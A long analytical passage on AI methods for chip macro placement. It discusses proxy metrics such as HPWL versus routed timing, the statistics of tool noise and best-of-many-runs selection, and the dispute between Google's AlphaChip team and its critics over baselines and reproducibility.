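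Macro HPWL can be misleading even as a guide to final wirelength. *EGGPlacer* (2026) tested four variants of a placement method that uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Within each benchmark, the average rank correlation between macro HPWL and final routed wirelength was −0.42, so variants with shorter macro wires tended to have longer wires overall, probably because macros packed close together leave the cells in awkward places. After DREAMPlace had placed the cells, the correlation rose to 0.52. Four variants of one method are a narrow sample, but the change of sign is a good reason to ignore claims based on macro HPWL alone.

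### Methods that optimise later results

Since about 2024, researchers have tried to train models on results closer to those of the finished chip. Chen and Han's method, PPAPlace, is the most direct attempt. They generated 5,000 placements of ten circuits, took each as far as global routing, and trained a neural network to predict the resulting timing from the positions of macros and cells. Because the network is differentiable, it also estimates which way each component should move to improve timing. PPAPlace feeds that estimate into DREAMPlace alongside wirelength and density, and adjusts the macros once more at the end.

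The table gives the average timing shortfall after routing on five circuits that Chen and Han kept out of training. The numbers are relative to Hier-RTLMP, which is set to 1.00, and lower is better. Chen and Han took several rows from earlier papers.

| Method | What guides it | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Wirelength and density | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| LaMPlace | Predicted timing, trained on estimates made before routing | 1.32 | 1.36 |
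| AutoDMP | Estimated wirelength, density and congestion | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| DREAMPlace 4.0 | Wirelength, with extra weight on slow paths before routing | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| MaskRegulate | Reinforcement learning with a reward for regularity | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Hier-RTLMP | Design hierarchy and dataflow | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Re²MaP | Hand-written layout costs | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PPAPlace | Predicted timing after global routing | 0.78 | 0.49 |

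PPAPlace performed best, though its developers ran the comparison. Three of the five test circuits are related to circuits in the training set. On the other two, both Ariane circuits, WNS improved by 15% instead of 26%. Re²MaP came second without any learned objective, so machine learning is not the only way to close the gap.

A 22% improvement in WNS also makes a chip much less than 22% faster. Suppose the clock target is 1 nanosecond and the slowest path misses it by 0.10 nanoseconds. Cutting that shortfall by 22% shortens the path's delay from 1.10 to 1.078 nanoseconds, which allows a clock about 2% faster. In Chen and Han's tests, power varied by less than 2% between placements of the same circuit, and the floorplan had already fixed the area.

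The predictor is itself a proxy, and optimising against it for too long can make the true timing worse. On one circuit, the final adjustment stage improved the true timing for about 20 steps, but made it worse after step 22 because the layout no longer resembled those in the training data. A correlation measured on ordinary placements may therefore not hold for the placements an optimiser finds.

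Other recent methods use routing results during optimization. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) routes its best candidate and uses the results to rearrange the macros, for up to four further rounds. This often helped, but on one processor design the slowest paths ran between groups of standard cells, and moving macros could affect them only indirectly. In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), an AI agent rewrote part of OpenROAD's placement code to accept slightly longer estimated wires in exchange for easier routing. Final wirelength fell, and clock period and power improved slightly on average.

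*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) trained reward models on expert layouts and found that macro HPWL agrees well with expert choices on two versions of Ariane but poorly on other designs. Ariane is the only test design Google has released, so a method that looks sound on it may not be sound elsewhere. On one Ariane version, the learned reward model that matched the expert most closely had overfitted, and it led to worse routing and timing than a model that matched less closely.

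### Two placements and what each adds to a forecast

An invented example shows how a layout with less wire can have a slower clock. A block has 100,000 nets averaging 100 micrometres, or 10 metres of wire in total, and its target clock period is 1 nanosecond. The team's usual software produces a layout whose slowest path takes 0.98 nanoseconds. An AI method then finds a layout with 5% less wire by moving one memory across the block, which lengthens ten nets from 300 to 900 micrometres. Those nets add only 6 millimetres to a total of 9.5 metres, so the wirelength score barely changes. But they lie on the slowest path, which now takes 1.08 nanoseconds and misses the target.

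| | Usual layout | AI layout |
|---|---|---|
| Total wire | 10.0 m | 9.5 m |
| Slowest path | 0.98 ns | 1.08 ns |
| Slack | +0.02 ns | −0.08 ns |
| Clock the chip can run at | 1.00 GHz (the target) | 0.93 GHz |
| Forecast that counts wirelength as performance | no change | 1.5 months ahead |
| Forecast that counts the clock | no change | 2.3 months behind |

The last two rows assume that this path sets the speed of the whole chip, and they use Epoch's 49% a year for price-performance. In practice, the team would keep the usual layout or repair the slower new one with stronger gates that use more power. The AI method would then contribute little or nothing, and the forecast 1.5 months would not occur.

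Published tests contain milder versions of this. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) gives DREAMPlace a better starting point. On Ariane, it cut routed wire by 2.3% but made WNS worse, which the paper describes as expected because the method doesn't model timing paths. Wire length and timing can also improve together. *MacroAgent* (2026), which uses language-model agents to design the algorithms that tidy up a macro placement, reports shorter wires and a 42.6% better WNS than DREAMPlace. The wires got shorter because the macros sat in more regular positions, and that regularity may have helped timing directly. Chen and Han's comparison also suggests that DREAMPlace is a weak baseline on timing.

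### When a proxy is good enough

Researchers have reasonable grounds for using wirelength. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses vision-language models to improve macro placements, argues that wirelength drives much of a chip's delay and power, and that final results reflect both the quality of the placement and the choices later tools make. Many academic benchmarks also lack the technology files needed for timing and power analysis. The paper still includes full-flow runs of four designs as a check.

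The argument works for comparing one placement algorithm with another. It is weaker for a forecast about the finished chip, because such a forecast has to exclude any advantage that later tools erase.

The proxy does not need to be accurate if it only generates candidates and the winner is chosen from routed results. At Chen and Han's 3.7 hours each, routing ten finalists takes 37 machine-hours, which is little compared with training. If the proxy carries no information about timing, the ten finalists are no better than ten random candidates, and the best of them will on average land in the top 9% for timing. Random search with the same routing check would then do as well as the trained network and use less compute. If the proxy is informative, the finalists will tend to be better than random candidates, and the training is worth the compute.

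For the defence to hold, the researchers have to report the routed result rather than the proxy, report power and timing together, and give the method they compare against the same number of routed attempts, since choosing the best of several runs improves any method's score. It also matters at what stage the result is checked. According to Cheng and colleagues, the final figures in Google's 2021 *Nature* paper were measured after placement optimisation, which includes global routing. In Cheng and colleagues' own flow, that step comes before the clock network is built, whereas the global routing that predicted final timing so well for Chen and Han comes after it.

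### What a forecaster may infer from a proxy gain

Many reinforcement learning papers since 2021 report only proxy metrics. Cheng and colleagues say that most macro placement methods that followed Google's were tested on old contest circuits, with no post-route figures for power, performance and area. The proxy numbers can also be unreliable. Madden (2026) points out that one method scored 1.67 in one paper and 3.35 in another.

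We can't infer anything about the finished chip from an improvement in macro HPWL alone. An improvement in global HPWL makes shorter routed wires and somewhat lower power likely. In Cheng and colleagues' results, power fell by a smaller percentage than wirelength. On one large design, a commercial placer's layout used 11% less wire and 4.9% less power than one produced by simulated annealing. On Ariane, the same placer's layout used 29% less wire than a human expert's but only 0.8% less power.

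A generous forecaster could therefore assume that power falls by half as much as wirelength. If every block on the chip had 5% less wire, power would fall by 2.5%, which equals about four weeks of progress at Epoch's rate of 40% a year for energy efficiency. With the ratio from Ariane, the saving would equal a day or two of progress. The best estimate of the effect on clock speed is zero, because the measured correlations between wirelength and timing are zero within their error.

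## Tool noise and the choice of the best run

Measurements of the routed layout, like those of a proxy, depend partly on chance. If an engineer runs a design through the same software twice, changing only something irrelevant such as the name of a cell, the two layouts can differ in clock speed, power and area. Engineers call this tool noise. A reported gain smaller than the noise may be luck. A team that runs its method many times and reports the best layout can also show a gain even if the method is no better than the old one.

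### Why a trivial change alters the layout

No program can find the best arrangement of millions of cells in a reasonable time, so design tools rely on heuristics, which usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. Commercial tools run many heuristics in a chain, each starting from the previous one's output. Suppose two positions suit a cell equally well, and the program breaks such ties by the order of cells in the input file. If the file is reordered, the cell goes to the other position, its neighbours shift, routing becomes congested in a different place, and the timing step strengthens different gates.

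In *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation* (2010), Jeong and Kahng showed that an early timing advantage can disappear in later design steps. They synthesised an encryption core eight times, for clock periods between 1.6 and 2.4 nanoseconds, then placed and routed every version for a 2-nanosecond clock. The version synthesised for the slowest clock had the worst timing after synthesis but the best timing after routing.

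Tools that always return the same layout for the same input can still be noisy. Cheng and colleagues point out that moving the clock target by one picosecond, or widening the floorplan by the smallest possible step, changes the output of the commercial macro placer they used. A single run of such a tool therefore gives one of many results it could have produced for nearly the same input.

### How large the noise is

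Chan, Kahng and Woo (2020), in *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction*, tested two commercial place-and-route tools on a 14-nanometre process. They shuffled the order of cells in the input file for an encryption core of about 15,000 cells and ran each tool on 100 versions. Routed wirelength varied by up to 7% with one tool and 2.5% with the other, though they did not reveal which was which. On a processor with 28 memories, they shifted a small keep-out area in the middle of the die by 6 to 18 micrometres. Wirelength then ranged from 3% below that of the original layout to 11.5% above it.

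Timing also varied when Chan and colleagues moved the 800-picosecond clock target of a BlackParrot processor up or down by as much as 3 picoseconds. The seven resulting layouts could run at 1.01 to 1.10 GHz with one tool, and at 1.04 to 1.10 GHz with the other. Jeong and Kahng had found similar swings on a 65-nanometre process ten years earlier, so improvements in the tools had not eliminated the noise.

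Repeated runs of whole placement methods give a better idea of the noise in published comparisons. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran Google's method 18 times and simulated annealing 6 times on each of two designs. In their 2025 assessment, they did the same on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The table gives the standard deviation (the typical distance of one run from the average) as a percentage of the average. The clock period is the target period plus the time by which the slowest path misses it.

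| Design and process | Placement method | Runs | Area | Power | Routed wire | Clock period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | Google's method | 18 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Ariane, 45 nm | Annealing | 6 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | Google's method | 18 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | Annealing | 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Ariane, 7 nm | Google's method | 9 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
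| Ariane, 7 nm | Annealing | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

These figures combine the randomness of the placement method with the noise of the tools that finish the layout. Area and power are fairly stable, so a 2% power saving on one of these designs would probably be real. The clock period varies by about 2% whatever the method, so a 2% faster clock in a single run is very weak evidence of an improvement.

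The noise isn't always this large. Hou and Pan (2026), in *When Is RTL Better?*, ran the OpenROAD flow on small circuits with five seeds, and the highest and lowest results differed by 0.3% in area and 0.6% in delay. *Bridging the Initialization Gap* (2025) started its placement method from 50 random seeds per circuit, and on three of the circuits the estimated wirelength varied by less than 0.4% from best to worst. But that estimate is made before routing, and the finished layouts may vary more. In the 2023 study, annealing's proxy cost on Ariane varied by 0.3%, while the clock period of the finished layouts varied by 2.4%.

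Noise can also occasionally produce a much worse result. Cheng and colleagues repeated the clustering of standard cells in Google's code with five seeds on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Four of the layouts missed the clock target by 95 to 104 picoseconds, and the fifth missed it by 398. With outliers like this, the median of several runs is a safer summary than the mean.

### How picking the best run creates a gain

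If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that one run falls below a level x, measured in standard deviations above the average, is Φ(x). The chance that all N runs fall below x is Φ(x)ᴺ. For ten runs, this chance is about one half at x = 1.5, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.933 and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. The best of ten runs therefore typically lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even though the method has not improved.

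| Runs tried | Best run, in standard deviations above average | Apparent gain with a 1% spread | Apparent gain with a 2% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The ten annealing runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane missed the 900-picosecond target by 107 picoseconds on average, and the best run missed it by 70. The best layout could therefore run at a 3.8% faster clock than the average one. A forecaster who mistook this gain from picking the best run for an improvement in method and applied it to a whole chip would credit AI with about five weeks of progress in price-performance at Epoch's rate.

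The effect of choosing the best run is limited to the quantity used to choose it and anything correlated with that quantity. In the 2023 study, each annealing result was the best of 320 parallel searches, which the software chose by proxy cost. Since proxy cost barely predicts timing, the 320 searches gave annealing little or no advantage in clock speed.

Comparing single runs can mislead even when nobody picks the best one. The main comparison in the 2025 assessment shows one layout per method for each design. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, a pre-trained version of Google's method missed the clock target by 108 picoseconds and annealing missed it by 124, so Google's method looks 1.6% faster. But that annealing run was the second worst of ten, and the average annealing run does as well as the Google layout. The difference in wirelength, however, is real. Annealing used 11% less wire on average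 than nine runs of Google's method trained from scratch, and that gap is many times the run-to-run spread.

### How many runs a 1% gain needs

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of runs each method needs in a comparison:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference the experimenter wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% test, which allows a false alarm in one out of twenty comparisons of equal methods. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 1% gain and a 2% standard deviation, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 runs of each method.

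The number of runs needed to detect a gain grows with the square of the spread. With a spread of 0.25%, typical of power in the table, two or three runs are enough to detect a 1% gain. With the 5.5% spread in wirelength that Google's method showed on the 45-nanometre Ariane, detecting a 1% gain would take about 475 runs.

The next table shows what smaller experiments can detect when the spread is 2%. It accounts for experimenters having to estimate the spread from the same few runs.

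| Runs per method | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 63 | 1% |

The most careful studies of placement used fewer than 63 runs. Cheng and colleagues used 5 to 18 runs for most of their stability tests and 30 for one that varied two seeds together, and these tests supplemented comparisons based on one layout per method. Chan and colleagues used 100 runs, but on a small core and to measure the noise itself. A paper that reports one run per design gives no estimate of the spread, so readers can't tell whether a 1% or 2% gain in clock speed is more than chance.

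Computing time explains much of this. 63 runs occupy one machine for about ten days at Chen and Han's 3.7 hours per run. If the method also has to train for 36 hours each time, as Google's did on Ariane, the training alone takes three months on one set of servers.

Spreading the runs over many circuits reduces the number needed on each one. Three runs on each of 20 circuits give 60 runs per method, which is nearly enough to detect an average gain of 1% if the true gain is similar on every circuit. If a method helps some circuits and hurts others, the average is less certain, and the experiment needs more circuits.

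### When the best of many runs is a real gain

A chip company can run the flow as often as its schedule and software licences permit and manufacture the best layout rather than an average one. If it picks the best of ten layouts, the faster clock is real, and customers benefit from it whether skill or luck produced it.

In 2010, Jeong and Kahng proposed running the flow several times, changing the clock target or a similar setting by a picosecond or so, and keeping the best layout. To find how many runs were worthwhile, they repeatedly drew a few layouts at random from 35 finished layouts of each of four designs. In most cases, the best of three was on average within 20 picoseconds of the best layout available. For one block, the worst outcome with three runs was more than 100 picoseconds better than with one. The method requires no machine learning and no change to the design tools.

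Part of the gain from choosing the best run can still disappear later if the timing estimates used to choose it are wrong. Jeong and Kahng compared the estimates of two place-and-route tools with those of a more exact signoff tool on 29 layouts of one core, and some differed by more than 200 picoseconds. Most of this error was systematic, and an error that affects every layout equally doesn't change which one is best. Random errors do matter, because the layout with the best estimate will tend to be one whose estimate is too optimistic, so the signoff result is the right one to report.

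The same argument applies to AI methods that generate many candidates. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* tries several macro arrangements and selects among them. On one design, the total timing shortfall ranged from 9.4 to 27.3 nanoseconds across its five candidates, while their areas differed by less than 1%. Exploring different arrangements is a legitimate part of the method, and a company could use the best candidate.

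A comparison is fair only if the baseline had the same search budget as the AI method. If an AI method keeps the best of 100 layouts and the conventional tool runs once, a 2% spread in results gives the AI method a 5% advantage even when the two are equally good. If both keep the best of 100, the advantage disappears. An equal budget also reflects the choice a company faces, since it could use the same computers to run its existing software more times.

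Methods can sensibly be compared using either an equal number of routed attempts or equal computing time. The first approach measures which method makes better layouts per attempt but ignores training time, while the second counts all computation, including training. On a single machine, 36 hours of training takes about as long as ten complete runs of a conventional flow, and picking the best of those runs would improve a clock with a 2% spread by about 3%. A method that trains for 36 hours has to beat that improved baseline or spread its training time over many designs. Google's researchers and their critics disagree about how much computation a fair test of Google's method requires.

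Researchers can reasonably report only their successful runs if they also count the computation spent on failed ones. Cheng and colleagues ran Google's code twice with the same seed on the same machine, and one run trained normally while the other failed to learn. They restarted failed runs at least twice before giving up on a design, as a company might.

### Choosing the best design, metric or candidate

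Researchers can also select results after the experiments are over, by emphasising the circuits on which their method did best. Suppose two equally good methods each run once on 20 circuits, and the clock varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2%. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8%, and the largest of the 20 differences in favour of the new method will typically be about 5%. An abstract could truthfully report a gain of "up to 5%" although the new method is no better than the old one. Vendors' best-case figures may be inflated in the same way.

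The more metrics a paper reports, the more likely it is that some will show an improvement by luck. If a paper compares two equally good methods on five metrics across 20 circuits, it makes 100 comparisons, and about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. About half of those will favour the new method. Choosing the main metric and the list of circuits before running the experiments prevents a paper from selecting these lucky results, as does reporting the average over all the circuits.

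Percentage changes in negative slack need care because slack is a small difference between two large numbers. Across the ten annealing runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane, total negative slack ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, and worst negative slack had a standard deviation of about 19%. Chen and Han reported a 22% improvement in worst negative slack, averaged over five circuits. If their flow were as noisy as this one and each figure came from one run, that improvement would be slightly less than two standard deviations. Hou and Pan's results suggest that OpenROAD, the flow Chen and Han used, may be less noisy, at least on small circuits.

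Picking the best run is even riskier when AI writes the circuit, because the circuit with the best score may not work. Hou and Pan examined 290 AI-written circuits from a public benchmark and could compare 215 of them with correct reference designs. Of these, 98 used fewer cells than the reference, but only 17 of the 98 passed the functional tests. Another 72 failed, and the results for the other nine were inconclusive.

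A margin for noise doesn't solve this problem. In a separate test with deliberately broken circuits, Hou and Pan ignored any difference in cell count below 5%, and two of the twelve broken circuits still looked better than their correct versions. One was an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requesters goes next. The correct version lets the requesters take turns and needs 82 cells, while the broken one always favours the same requester and needs 17.

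## The dispute over Google's macro placement method and the choice of baseline

Repeated runs and routed results reduce the effect of luck on a comparison, but they don't make it fair if the competing method is weak. Google's macro placement method is the best-documented case. Its developers and critics have argued for years about which layouts it has to beat and how much computation a fair test requires.

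### The 2021 claim

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described how reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a chip. They wrote that fifty years of research had failed to automate this work, which took engineers months. Their software took under six hours, and they reported that its floorplans matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area.

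The main comparison tested Google's method against human experts and RePlAce, an academic placement program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), on five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. Goldie and Mirhoseini explain in conference slides that they froze the macro positions from each method and let the same commercial tool finish the placement. They also compared their method with simulated annealing, but reported no power or timing figures for that comparison. On the day of publication, Google Research announced that engineers had already used the method in production for the next TPU.

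### How the method works

The neural network takes the netlist as input in the form of a graph and places the macros one at a time on a coarse grid. It cannot handle standard cells individually, so a partitioning program first groups them into clusters. For the Ariane processor core, the program groups about 83,000 cells into 799 clusters.

Once the network has placed every macro, an older type of program places the clusters of cells between them by treating the connections as springs. When training on the proxy cost ends, the best arrangement goes to a commercial tool, which places the individual cells and routes the wires. In the TPU design flow, simulated annealing refined the network's arrangement before it went to the commercial tool.

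The network can also be pre-trained, which means training it on blocks from earlier chips before it places a new one. For the *Nature* results, Google pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks, and the six hours in the headline claim do not include that time. Google now calls the method AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the pre-training blocks come from previous TPU generations and include memory controllers and network blocks.

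### What Google released and what it kept

Google published code under the name Circuit Training in January 2022, seven months after the paper. It released the proxy cost calculation and the program that positions the clusters only as compiled binaries, and did not release its annealing code, the TPU blocks or the pre-training data. The public code also differs from the published description in places. For example, it links only components that are directly connected, whereas the published method also accounted for the number of registers between them.

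Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, call the method fully open-source. They point out that outsiders can inspect every line of the reinforcement learning code and that a separate Google team replicated the *Nature* results before the release. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that neither the data nor the code was fully available, and that they knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. The two statements are compatible because outsiders can run the method but lack the Google blocks they would need to repeat the comparison in the *Nature* paper.

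### The study inside Google

A second group at Google, which had access to the TPU blocks and the internal code, had doubts. Its draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, by Bae and colleagues, gave annealing two more kinds of move, a simple method for choosing the starting layout, and the same computing budget as the learned method. Google did not approve the draft for publication, but it became public in 2022.

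Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) summarises the results. The improved annealing usually found a lower proxy cost than reinforcement learning did, in less time. On 17 public IBM circuits, the reinforcement learning method's estimated wirelength was about 20% longer than that of earlier methods. On one of these circuits, RePlAce's wirelength was 27.5 and the reinforcement learning method's was 44.1, partly because Google's grid forces small macros apart. Pre-training helped little on Google's own blocks.

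The IBM circuits date from a 2004 benchmark, and Google's researchers consider such designs outdated. They also reject the draft as a whole. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at Google concluded in 2022 that the experiments did not support the draft's claims, and that one-line scripts gave much better results for the learned method than the draft reported. Outsiders can check the results on the IBM circuits but not those on the TPU blocks, which matter most. For the TPU blocks, the public has only the conflicting accounts of two Google teams.

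### The first outside test

Cheng's group at UCSD published its first assessment in 2023. It tested three open designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, on 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes, and took every layout through routing. The group trained Google's method, Circuit Training, from scratch on each design, using 8 graphics processors (GPUs) and 26 collectors, the parallel jobs that generate practice placements. Annealing ran 320 searches for 12.5 hours. Cadence's commercial macro placer gave the best layouts overall, followed by annealing and then Google's method. A chip designer from IBM also beat Google's method.

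The group also suspected that Google's method had an undisclosed advantage, but later work doesn't support this. Before the network starts, Google's code uses a rough placement from the synthesis tool to balance the clusters, a step that the *Nature* paper did not mention. In the 2023 experiments, this information improved key metrics by 7–10%, and Markov treats this as evidence that the paper left out part of the method. Goldie and colleagues later removed the rough placement on a TPU block and found nearly the same result. Cheng and colleagues then repeated their own test with the newer code on a 7-nanometre design, and the routed wire was 5% shorter without the initial placement.

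### Markov's critique and the inquiry at *Nature*

*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combines the findings of the two studies. Markov's 2024 article is a later version of this preprint. Several of his objections do not depend on new experiments. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported results for five blocks out of many and did not say how many macros each contained. They did not describe the human experts' qualifications or how long the experts worked. They claimed better timing although the proxy cost contains no timing term, and they ran no test of statistical significance. They ran RePlAce on clustered netlists, although its developers designed it for circuits with millions of separate cells.

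Markov goes further and alleges selective reporting and research misconduct. A former Google researcher made similar allegations in a lawsuit over his dismissal. Goldie and colleagues deny all the allegations. They cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator states that the researcher said he had no evidence of fraud.

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023, warning that others had questioned its performance claims. Goldie and colleagues say the editors finished a second review in April 2024 and found "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal published an addendum by the original team and removed the note. Markov objects that the addendum adds results for only one more undisclosed TPU block. The article that had introduced the paper in *Nature* was retracted by its author. The editors' decision counts against the charge of misconduct,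 but it does not show how AlphaChip compares with a good commercial tool.

Many people in the dispute have a stake in it. Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and according to Goldie and colleagues he co-wrote the *Stronger Baselines* draft without saying so in his article. Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher at UCSD, supervised Markov's doctorate, helped develop RePlAce and reviewed the original paper for *Nature*. On the other side, Goldie and Mirhoseini founded an AI chip design company, and Dean works for Google. Results that outsiders can re-run therefore deserve more weight than either side's statements.

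### The objections of Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean

Goldie and colleagues make five main objections to the 2023 assessment:

- **No pre-training.** They compare this to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go program, before it had ever seen a game. On Ariane, they report, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.
- **Too few collectors.** The assessment used 26, about a twentieth of the 512 in the *Nature* work.
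- **Half the GPUs.** It used 8 instead of 16, and an earlier Google study had found that more GPUs gave better placements as well as faster ones.
- **No training to convergence.** For the four test cases with published training curves, Cheng's group stopped after 160,000 to 350,000 steps. On two of them the network was still improving, and on the other two the training had become unstable.
- **Unrepresentative designs.** Google's blocks used processes below 7 nanometres, where congestion appears at lower densities. The weights in the proxy cost would probably need adjustment for a 45-nanometre process.

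They also object to the comparison with commercial tools. Cadence's software is secret and, they say, came out years after their method, so its developers might have built on their work. They say that Google engineers raised several of these concerns with Cheng's group before publication. Markov says that the engineers reviewed the work and raised no objections. Outsiders can test the technical objections but can't tell whose account of those conversations is right.

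### The released weights under test

In August 2024, Google released a version of the network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on each of their designs. They used 256 collectors, doubled the training from 200 to 400 iterations, and added an academic model of a 7-nanometre process.

They also strengthened the annealing baseline. The software now runs eighty searches in parallel and, nine times during the run, replaces the others with copies of the best eight, an idea that dates from 1994. The new version uses a quarter of the processor threads of the 2023 version and improved the proxy cost by up to 26%.

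The table gives each method's routed wire length as a percentage of pre-trained AlphaChip's, so a figure below 100 means the method used less wire.

| Design | Process | Annealing | Commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | 45 nm | 80 | 81 | 94 |
| Ariane | 12 nm | 89 | 84 | 104 |
| Ariane | 7 nm | 87 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | 45 nm | 87 | 70 | 78 |
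| BlackParrot | 12 nm | 87 | 66 | 71 |
| BlackParrot | 7 nm | 82 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool Group (324 macros) | 45 nm | 102 | 91 | 96 |
| MemPool Group | 12 nm | 102 | 86 | 93 |
| MemPool Group | 7 nm | 99 | 85 | 90 |

The commercial tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases, annealing in seven, and RePlAce in six. Google's method had beaten RePlAce in 2021, but Cheng and colleagues ran a newer version of RePlAce than Google had. Power followed the same pattern on the larger designs, with smaller differences. The commercial tool's layouts drew 3% less power than AlphaChip's on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot and 8% less on the 12-nanometre MemPool Group.

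The timing results are less one-sided. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, the human expert's layout could run at a clock speed 12% higher than AlphaChip's, and the commercial tool's layout at one 9% higher. These gaps are hard to attribute to noise. But AlphaChip's clock was about 5% faster than the commercial tool's on the 45-nanometre Ariane, and its total timing shortfall was smaller than annealing's in at least five of the nine cases. Each figure comes from one layout per method, and clock speeds on these designs vary by about 2% from run to run, so the smaller timing differences are weak evidence about either method.

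AlphaChip used far more computing time than the other methods. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, it needed 64 hours, or about 21,500 processor-hours if one GPU counts as ten processors. Annealing needed about 900 processor-hours and the commercial tool fewer than 3. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their machines train 2.6 times more slowly than the setup Google recommends, but adjusting for this would still leave AlphaChip at about a day, against 20 minutes for the commercial tool. These figures exclude the pre-training, which Google had already done, and the price of the commercial licence.

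### Which objections the new test answers

| Objection to the 2023 study | What changed in the later assessment | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Google's released weights, plus the group's own pre-training | No, except for blocks that resemble the practice blocks |
| 26 collectors instead of 512 | 256 collectors | Mostly not |
| 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Still 8, with the batch size used in *Nature* | Formally yes, but probably unimportant |
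| No training to convergence | Twice the iterations, and repeated attempts after failures | Mostly not |
| Old processes and unrepresentative designs | An academic 7-nanometre process and Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane | Partly, because no test design is an AI chip |
| Newer commercial software | Versions from 2019 onwards | No |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training improves the method's results. On BlackParrot, the pre-trained network's placements needed 31% less wire than those of a network without pre-training at 45 nanometres, and 22% less at 7. On the 7-nanometre MemPool Group, only the pre-trained network converged. The 2023 assessment therefore understated what the method could do on large designs, but the gain was too small for it to overtake the commercial tool. Cheng and colleagues also did not see the speedup that Google had reported on Ariane. Networks with and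 without pre-training took a similar time to reach a good placement.

The evidence on GPUs is indirect but fairly strong. Google's engineers had recommended the eight-GPU setup because it allows a large batch, which makes training more stable. Cheng and colleagues also trained the method on Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane, for which Google has published reference results. Their proxy cost was 0.761 with the released weights and 0.772 without them, both better than the 0.787 of Google's best published run. They would have been unlikely to beat Google's figure if they had given the method too little computation or run it incorrectly. Annealing reached 0.750 on the same design, with an estimated wirelength 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. Google's file lacks the information needed for timing, so this comparison stops before routing.

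Google's addendum mentions production use on blocks with more than 500 macros. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a test case with 532 macros. The untrained network failed on it, and the pre-trained one took 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours and produced a layout with 12% less estimated wire than the pre-trained network's. The commercial tool took about five minutes and produced one with 22% less.

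The objection about commercial software matters for deciding who deserved credit in 2021. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the version of Cadence's macro placer available in 2019 produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip with its 2024 weights, and about the same clock speed. The software's release date matters less for a forecast, because a chip company chooses among the tools it can buy now.

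Cheng and colleagues list the criticisms in an appendix and conclude that no gap remains, but some gaps do. They still used half as many GPUs and collectors as the *Nature* team, and they kept one setting of the proxy weights for all processes. They also left out an improvement that Google has recommended since 2021, which replaces the spring-based program with DREAMPlace, because they wanted to test the published method. They ran this version on three designs at a reviewer's request, but reviewers later advised against including it, and the results appear only in the project's online repository. The journal article therefore tests the 2021 method more thoroughly than it tests the best version of AlphaChip.

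The most important gap is that the released network was pre-trained on TPU blocks and then tested on general-purpose processors, while Google uses it on new TPU blocks that resemble the old ones. An earlier Google study found that pre-training on diverse blocks mainly saved time, while pre-training on previous versions of the same block improved quality somewhat. If AlphaChip has a real advantage, it is probably on blocks similar to those it was pre-trained on, and outsiders can't test that without TPU designs.

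The debate has since quieted. A leading design automation journal accepted the extended assessment in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review, and has published it. Cheng and colleagues name two other research groups that have replicated their annealing results.

### What the use in TPUs shows

Google has sent several chips with AlphaChip layouts to be manufactured. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, as well as 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. They say that the method's lead over human experts grew with each generation and that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, extended the method for its own chips.

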